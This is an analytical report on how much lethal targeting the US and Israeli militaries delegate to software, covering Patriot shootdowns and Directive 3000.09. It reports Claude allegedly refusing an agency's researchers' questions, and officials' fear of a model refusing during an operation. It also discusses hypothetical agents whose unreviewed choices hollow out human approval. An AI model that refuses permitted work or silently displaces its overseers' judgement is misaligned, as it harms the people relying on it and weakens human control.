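# How Far the US and Israeli Militaries Have Delegated Lethal Decisions to Machines in Practice

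## What counts as handing a lethal decision to a machine?

The US and Israeli militaries use software to find, rank and track the people and places they may attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used such systems in Gaza. The best-known American system is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Both militaries say that a human decides every lethal strike.

That assurance can be true and still leave most of the question unanswered. An officer might approve every strike in his sector by pressing a key forty times in a shift. Each target reaches his screen with a name, an address, a proposed bomb and a forecast of civilian deaths already attached. He didn't choose any of the names, and if he never opens the files behind them, it is hard to say what he decides beyond letting the process run.

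Leaders have long relied on other people's work when making lethal decisions. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* (2025) points out that a leader's certainty about who a target is, and why the target matters, almost always rests on intelligence analysis. Relying on earlier work can't by itself count as giving up the decision, because by that standard hardly any general has ever made one. Software changes who or what does the earlier work, and whether any person examines it closely before it reaches the leader.

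### One target, six stages

"Kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine names six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual that the Joint Chiefs of Staff have since revised, gives the inputs and outputs of each. People have to make choices along the way. Suppose, for example, that an army suspects a man in a crowded city of commanding a rocket crew.

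At the find stage, something draws attention to him, such as calls made around launch times, an informer's tip, or a figure in drone video. Analysts then decide whether to suspect him. They can drop him, put him on a list of people and places that no one may strike, keep watching him, or put him forward as a potential target. If he is really a plumber whose customers make him look suspicious, the mistake starts here, and later stages may or may not catch it.

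Fixing a target means confirming his identity and locating him precisely enough for a weapon. The staff also estimate how long he will stay exposed. For example, they might establish that he lives on the third floor of a block of flats and is usually home after eight. Tracking then means keeping him in view. If the sensors lose him, the staff have to fix him again, and perhaps find him again first.

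Most of the explicit decisions are made at the stage also called "target". Staff check that the targeted person fits the commander's guidance, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when troops may use force) allow an attack, and that no restriction protects the person or the building. They pick a weapon and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian deaths and damage to civilian property. Someone with the authority then approves or rejects the strike. Approval comes before the "engage" stage, which covers passing on the order, choosing the moment and firing. Crews are supposed to keep checking until they fire, since a school bus may pull up outside. At the "assess" stage, staff judge what the strike did and whether to recommend another.

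The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe find, fix, track and assess as heavy on surveillance, and target and engage as heavy on decision-making. That is probably a fair account of who is busy at each stage, but it makes the decision to suspect one particular man in a whole city look like a product of sensors. The surveillance stages are also where software has the most to offer. *What is the kill chain*, a plain-language guide to the same six stages from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, says that automated recognition speeds up find and fix, video analysis helps with tracking, and ranking algorithms help to choose a weapon. Coordinating a fire mission by hand, from detection to opening fire, could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer.

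A civilian-harm threshold is a number of expected civilian deaths that determines whether a strike may go ahead or who must approve it. Such a number can inform a person's judgement or replace it. American doctrine once contained such a figure, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Removed Non-Combatant Casualty Cut-Off Value From Doctrine in 2018* records its removal. Under the 2018 manual, casualty estimates alone cannot determine whether a strike goes ahead, but targets whose expected damage exceeds a regional command's criteria are still referred to the defense secretary or the president. Whoever or whatever produces the estimate therefore has some influence over who makes the decision.

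### Nomination, approval and the time between them

A nomination is a proposal to target a person, building or object. An approval is an authorised person's permission to strike it. In the American process, several steps can separate the two, even without artificial intelligence. Subordinate commands nominate targets, intelligence agencies vet them and raise concerns, and operations staff validate them against the commander's guidance and the law. The remaining targets go into a draft priority list, which the joint commander approves, rejects or changes. By then, targeting staff have condensed each target folder into a brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. One approval may cover a great many targets.

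How much time anyone has depends on the kind of target. A deliberate target is one that staff prepare in advance and keep on a list; a dynamic target is one that forces find and strike during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in its 2021 edition, warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. A moving truck can be a deliberate target if planners had time to schedule it, and a building can be a dynamic one if somebody noticed it an hour ago. (The Air Force reissued this doctrine on 1 May 2026 with 50 revised definitions, according to the US Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), so older wording needs its date.)

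The difference between planned and dynamic targets matters when judging claims about how long a reviewer looked. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the six stages only to confirm decisions that people made earlier, unless something has changed. An officer who spends half a minute on such a target may be doing the job properly, provided that someone spent days on it beforehand and the facts still hold. Nobody may have studied a dynamic target beforehand, so half a minute could be all the human thought it gets. The same general standards of care apply to dynamic targets, but according to the manual, staff may know less about them before they strike.

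### What the law asks

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, puts three duties on the people who plan, order or carry out an attack.

Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. For the man in the flat, the question is whether he really commands a rocket crew. Even if he does, proportionality makes an attack unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no common measure for comparing the deaths of a neighbour's children with the advantage of killing a rocket crew's leader, so a casualty forecast can inform this judgement but can't settle it. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians and doing whatever is feasible to that end. Here it might mean checking the identification again, using a smaller bomb, or waiting until he drives somewhere alone.

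The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, holds that people must make these determinations themselves. Its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks in the process. Some states already use software to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. The ICRC worries about a person acting as a "human rubber stamp" by attacking on the software's output without weighing the other information reasonably available.

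How far a commander may rely on a machine before crossing that line is less settled. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) finds broad agreement that the law permits some reliance but not unlimited reliance, though the limits are still debated. People remain legally responsible however little they check the machine's output, but a military can still delegate the decision itself. It has delegated a decision in practice when the machine's output settles it.

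### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

Most public argument has been about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such a weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence, and that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Humans still decide beforehand what kind of target the weapon will engage. They set a target profile, a set of characteristics that the sensors can match, and the weapon applies it to whatever the sensors detect.

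A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons but does not itself release a weapon. It may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast where a unit will move) or recommend (nominate a target, propose a munition). Support systems can be used at nearly any stage of the targeting process, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only at the point of attack. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack him unless something intervenes, but the same mistake by a support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it.

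The safety case for support systems depends entirely on that last step. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* presents the usual argument that the tools give a trained targeting officer better data and the officer decides. This may well describe good practice, but it is a claim about what the officer does, which the software's design can't guarantee.

A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person approves, and "on the loop" if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The same equipment can allow both. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself.

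Phrases like "in the loop" are useful for describing the moment of firing, but much less so for what happens before it. If a human was in the loop, somebody could have said no, but that leaves open what they knew and who drew up the options. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues similarly that a state can keep a human nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the available options.

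### Four grades of delegation

A finer scale helps, and it has to apply to individual stages of the kill chain rather than a whole weapon or army.

| Grade | What the machine does | What the person does | For the man in the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorting | Filters, labels or combines information | Forms the suspicion and makes the choice | Software pulls out every video clip of his street; an analyst watches them |
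| 2. Recommendation with investigation | Proposes an answer | Examines the evidence behind it and can reject it | Software names him; an analyst checks the calls, the informer and the address |
| 3. Recommendation with signature | Proposes an answer | Approves it without an independent look | Software names him; an officer accepts the name |
| 4. Action | Carries out the step itself | Can at most stop it, or never hears of it | Software adds him to the strike list, or a weapon fires on his car |

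*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, uses a simpler range, from systems that offer options a human can accept or reject to systems that act without real-time authorisation. But "accept or reject" covers both an analyst who spends an afternoon reviewing a name and an officer who spends a few seconds. This report therefore separates these cases into grades 2 and 3, and nearly all the hard evidence about Israeli and American practice concerns that distinction.

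That split is also the hardest to see from outside, because the software, the button and the log entry may all be identical. At grade 3 the officer gives nominal approval, meaning approval without independently looking at the evidence for the target. Haste encourages this, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun argue that at worst a support system used this way effectively becomes an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". The comparison to an autonomous weapon seems about right as a description of what happens to the person targeted, but it is a little too strong if taken literally, since an officer who approves everything today could still refuse tomorrow.

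The boundary of Grade 1 is also unclear, because software that ranks a list influences which items nobody reads. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives an example from data fusion, the combining of data from many sensors into one picture. A radar reports a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracker reports one at 38. Software may interpret these as the same vehicle, seen from different angles and with different delays, and show the commander a single truck, though nobody has approved that interpretation.

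Davidovic's larger argument concerns agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Given a goal in plain words, such an agent could choose where to point each sensor, resolve conflicts between reports and judge when it has enough evidence to propose a target. She concludes that human judgement at those stages would then lose its effect, even if a person gave final approval. She grants that it is unclear how far militaries have got in developing such agents, so her argument concerns a possible design and is not evidence about current strikes. Human analysts also interpret evidence, and their commanders rarely see them do it, but a commander can ask an analyst to explain a judgement and hold the analyst accountable for the answer.

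Because each stage is graded separately, one operation can have several grades. In the case of the man in the flat, the find stage would be grade 3 if software picked him out from his phone records and nobody reviewed that choice. Fix and track would be grade 1 if two analysts watched drone footage for an evening to make sure he was home, with software only marking the clips in which people appeared. Proportionality would be grade 3 if a program estimated that six neighbours would die and the officer took the figure as given. A pilot might then confirm the building and release the bomb by hand. Several humans would have been in the loop, some of them careful, but the analysts would have established only that the man was home, and the claim that he was a commander would still rest on the software alone.

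A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode shows the opposite pattern. When it engages, it is at grade 4, the top of the scale. But if its crew switched it on against incoming missiles, in airspace they had reason to think held nothing else, people had already decided what it should shoot at and left only the timing to the machine. Whether that delegates more or less than the strike on the flat depends on which choice matters most. If the worry is that the wrong person will die, the most important choice is probably whom to suspect, and software can make that choice even in an operation where a human pulls every trigger.

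## What do American and Israeli rules require of the person who approves?

If software can pick out a person to strike, a lot depends on what the rules require of the officer who approves the strike. American officials and their critics usually point to Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) The nearest public Israeli equivalent is an explanation the IDF released in June 2024. The American directive covers weapons at length but barely touches the software that proposes targets, which is the subject of the much less detailed Israeli explanation.

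### How the directive divides weapons

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, points them out to the operator, puts the selected ones in order and times the shot. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks in a single selection, but not a model of tank, because the department treats that as a general class.

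The classification depends mostly on the word "selected", and the department defines target selection only as identifying a target for engagement. If a drone's software draws a box around a figure on a roof and the operator presses a button to accept it, he has apparently selected the target in the directive's sense, whether he watched the figure for an hour first or barely glanced at the screen. Recommendation with investigation and recommendation with signature, grades 2 and 3 on the scale above, therefore both count as semi-autonomous.

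"Intended" is also imprecise. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known requirement is that both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An annotated copy from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, shows that the department kept this wording from 2012. The phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that neither version specifies what levels are appropriate.

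There is a reasonable case for leaving the standard open. A crew facing a salvo of incoming missiles can't deliberate as long as a planner who has a week, and a single fixed standard would probably either take the crew too long to meet or demand too little of the planner.

The bigger problem for anyone judging an approval is that the requirement falls on the people who design and field the weapon, who must make human judgment possible. The weapon's displays must be easy for a trained operator to understand and show clearly what the system is doing, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its data sources. These rules would help an operator who wanted to know why a weapon had flagged something, but the weapon would still comply if the operator ignored the displays. Under the directive, the people who authorise or operate weapons are to use "appropriate care" and follow the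 law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must also certify that their operators are trained to exercise judgment.

The directive's idea of an accident has a similar limit. The department wrote the directive to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning mainly force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If software mistakes a plumber for a rocket commander, an officer approves him by name and the bomb hits his flat, the military has in one sense hit the man it intended to target. One could reply that it intended to kill a rocket commander, so the definition does cover the plumber. The wording allows either reading, but most of the safeguards (testing, protection against tampering, clear displays) are meant to stop a weapon from going astray, and in this case the weapon hit the target the officer approved.

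### Who reviews the weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon is reviewed again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers must verify that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. If it can't finish its attack within the time and area its commanders intend, it must break off or get input from an operator. Lawyers must also have reviewed the weapon.

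These requirements are demanding, but all of them apply before the first strike. Reviewers must, however, confirm that someone will monitor changes in how forces use the weapon. In principle, this monitoring could detect operators who had stopped looking at their targets, but the directive doesn't require anyone to measure whether operators look.

Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. The exemptions cover purely semi-autonomous weapons, weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against attacking equipment. A Patriot battery shooting down missiles in auto-fire mode seems to fall in the last group. For any other weapon, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

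In remarks that Breaking Defense published, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover early research and experiments. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

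### Software that only recommends

Near the start, the directive excludes from its scope autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". For the man in the flat, this is the most important line. A program that turns phone records into a list of suspects doesn't release a weapon. It sends a name to an analyst or an officer, and a pilot drops a guided bomb, perhaps days later. On the usual reading, the directive may apply to the bomb but not to the program that picked the man.

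*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, disputes that reading. It argues that the department's own definition depends on what a system does, so software that selects targets and directs weapons should count just as a drone does. CSIS wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so it isn't arguing for restraint. The argument works well for software that runs the whole sequence by itself, but less well when an officer signs whatever appears. The definition CSIS proposes keeps the words "without further intervention by a human operator", so the officer's signature would take the software outside the definition again. CSIS also writes that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within scope, which is much broader than its definition.

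Some rules do apply to systems that recommend targets. The law of war applies to whoever plans or approves the attack, and targeting doctrine requires staff to vet and validate nominations. In February 2020, the Defense Department also adopted ethical principles for its AI, and the directive reproduces them. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the use of AI. Those who work with it need an appropriate understanding of the technology, along with auditable methods and data. These principles aren't limited to weapons, so they presumably cover targeting software. But they are very general, and an officer with forty names to review couldn't use them to decide which files to open.

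Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision sets a standard for approving a target that software has recommended.

### "Any lawful use"

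In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption across the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. That month he also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This language stops suppliers from setting conditions on the use of their products that are stricter than the law. Neither step revised Directive 3000.09, so an officer approving a strike had the same duties under it as before.

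Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, takes its chronology from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

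Neither ban clearly covers a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve, so Claude's reported use in the campaign against Iran may not have breached either. The two sides' dispute over weapons concerned grade 4, where the machine acts. Even if Anthropic had kept its terms, they would have done little to stop an officer from approving targets without looking at them.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court found the designation invalid under a military procurement statute and unconstitutional as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under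 the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the procurement statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person".

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority relied partly on the company's control over training and possible updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government also cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if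 a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable and did not require a hostile motive, but the dissenting judge thought the 2018 act did.

Software that refuses to help is a serious worry. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* raises a similar one about outside suppliers determining a state's options. But an officer can also lose control of a decision to software that always produces an answer.

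Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, telling the court that the designation came before the reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

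The court had still not decided two days later. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The exclusion under the 2018 act meanwhile remains in force despite the California injunction, which covers only the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

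### The revision that is due

In June, while both cases were pending, President Trump made the department's position on suppliers a general policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

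The memorandum also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. No revised text appears to have been published by late November, so the 2023 version is still the standard for judging practice.

Trump set the same 90-day deadline for a policy on AI in national security systems generally. That policy could matter more than the revised directive, since it might cover targeting software that isn't part of a weapon. He also ordered a classified annex and rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI, along with its associated guidance. The new memorandum holds commanders accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and Americans' civil liberties, but it sets no requirements for checking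 a target.

### The Israeli account

In June 2024, eight months into the war in Gaza and after press reports about its targeting software, the IDF explained how it uses the software. According to the IDF, the software does not order strikes, analysts must investigate each of its suggestions independently, and an authorised officer must approve the target.

On paper, the Israeli procedure requires more of people than Directive 3000.09 does. It applies to software that only recommends, and it requires somebody to investigate the recommendation, which is grade 2 on the scale. If the testimony from Gaza shows that officers accepted names nobody had investigated, then the army departed from the procedure it describes in public. American officers could accept such names without breaching the directive, though they might well breach targeting doctrine or the law of war.

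The protection the Israeli rule gives depends on what "independently" means. Suppose software names the man in the flat because of his phone calls, and an analyst checks him in another database that draws on the same calls. That check would tell the analyst nothing new about him. An analyst who listened to the calls, or asked whether the informer had ever met the man, would be testing the software's suggestion. The public explanation doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of check. It also doesn't make clear whether the approving officer has to look at any evidence or may rely on the analyst's review.

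Israel has not published the internal orders behind the explanation, so outsiders can't tell how closely the explanation follows them. It also has not published which ranks may approve each kind of target, its current civilian-harm thresholds, or test results showing how often the software is wrong. It has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, which defines terms and sets a review procedure for weapons. Some of this secrecy has a military reason, since an enemy who knew the thresholds could plan around them. There is less reason to keep secret a general rule that an officer must open the file.

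### What neither set of rules specifies

The published rules leave gaps, some of which classified orders or local procedures may fill. Neither military's published rules set a minimum time for reviewing a target. A single minimum for every strike would make little sense because preparation varies so much between deliberate and dynamic targets, but a military could set one for people whom software nominated and nobody had studied before.

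Neither the American nor the Israeli rules specify what evidence the approving officer must see. The American rules on displays apply to weapons, and the Israeli rules require the analyst to investigate. An officer in either army could approve the man in the flat as a target from a one-line summary without clearly breaking these rules.

The published rules don't set a tolerated error rate either. The American directive aims to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the department gives no number. A commander told that a program is right nine times in ten could not determine from the published rules whether that is accurate enough for a list of people to kill.

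Finally, neither country's rules require a record, for each strike, of what the machine recommended and what the reviewer did with it. By contrast, Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Without a similar record for targets, an investigator would struggle to work out the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change), or even which strikes began with a machine's suggestion.

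## Which weapons already fire on a machine's decision?

With some weapons, nobody approves the individual shot. Most of these grade 4 weapons defend a ship, a base or a city against things flying towards it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace group PAX, gives Phalanx and Goalkeeper as early examples. Both are guns that navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. PAX campaigns against autonomous weapons but grants that defensive ones like these have caused far less legal and ethical concern.

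Navies automate such guns because there is so little time to stop a missile. One flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds. If a gun can hit it only in the last two kilometres, the crew has about six seconds to fire. A person would use up most of that time noticing the missile, deciding whether it is a threat and pressing a button.

### What people set beforehand

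People decide where to place an air-defence weapon and when to switch it to automatic. They set its target profile using things a radar can measure, such as speed, height and course. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, also forecasts where each rocket will land, so crews needn't fire interceptors at rockets heading for open ground. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can also engage targets by itself if the crew sets it to.

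The fullest public account of a weapon's automatic mode concerns the Patriot missile system. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the practical difference between its two modes is that, if the operator does nothing, a battery in semi-automatic mode holds its fire and one in automatic mode shoots. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

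One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where radar can more easily misidentify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. In 1991 crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because a person couldn't manage each step in time. Hawley thinks the Army came out of that war trusting the mode far too much.

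### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles, and their radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent it a coded query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

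In the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles. They covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's device for answering Patriot's identification query had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

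The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the battery was working without direct contact with its headquarters. In the board's account, the crew launched the missile, so the Tornado case looks more like grade 3, where a human approves a machine's recommendation, than grade 4. A minute is a long time in missile defence, and the board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

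US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the faulty device. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a reply from the aircraft would have prevented the shot and that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes.

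After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

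Central Command's summary contradicts Hawley on the most important point, his claim that nobody decided to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary found that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and became more confident because their readings agreed. It also found that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley was writing 14 years later, but he had led the Army's study of the human side of both shootdowns, and his team had read documents from the official inquiries. His version also explains how a summary could report an order to get ready as an order to launch. It is probably the better account, though the inquiry reports that could settle the matter are classified.

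### How often Patriot was wrong

Patriot's error rate in that war looks high as a share of engagements but low as a share of coalition flights. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries hit friendly aircraft, and Hawley (2007) calls this 18% rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, put the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000.

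Both figures are right. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged, so even a very small chance of error per flight could mean that a large share of its shots were fired at friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to software that searches a city's phone records for a few rocket commanders.

The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, connecting the batteries better with other radars, and fixing the identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

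Giving operators more control helps only if they have the skills to use it. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's board of inquiry, quoted in Hawley's 2007 report, called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

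After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war, and no battery fired again during the campaign.

Later changes were less drastic. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists software that identifies aircraft better and satellite radios that link battalions to the headquarters with authority over engagements. By 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot could be wrong and teaching crews to question it. But training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script. In his view,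 an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, whatever mode it is formally in. He doesn't oppose automation, and he thinks operators who tried to manage every shot in a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

### A human decision on good data

People can also misidentify targets when the decision is left to them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

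Vincennes carried Aegis, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that its sensor data were accurate. But one identity signal misled the crew. The ship received a single transmission of a code that Iranian F-14s used, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and from then on much of the air-defence team treated the contact as an F-14.

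The airliner was climbing, and one sailor's own display would have shown this, but he repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. By the end he was yelling. Medical experts suggested that this might be "scenario fulfillment". He was sure that a fighter was attacking, and his mind may have rejected readings that didn't fit.

The officer advising the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking them, although a quick look at his console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. Once the aircraft was within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

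Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone would have been decisive with so little time left. He judged the captain's decision reasonable but wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, so people still had to make that judgement.

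The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification on a screen, while Rogers believed colleagues who had misread a correct one, and neither had long to check. A clearer display might have changed the outcome on Vincennes, but requiring a human to decide would not have, because Rogers was already making the decision.

### Weapons that go looking for a target

Unlike air-defence weapons, which wait for something to approach, a loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until there is a target, then dives into it and explodes. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, separates loitering weapons that can engage targets autonomously from those that can't. The Israeli Harpy homes in on radar emissions. Its launch crew chooses the area and the kind of target, and the weapon selects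 the particular radar, which puts it at grade 4. Harop, another Israeli model, relies on an operator to guide it to the target.

Software can find a radar relatively easily by detecting its transmissions, but these don't show who is near the antenna. Whoever launches a Harpy therefore has to judge the risk to civilians beforehand, for every radar it might find.

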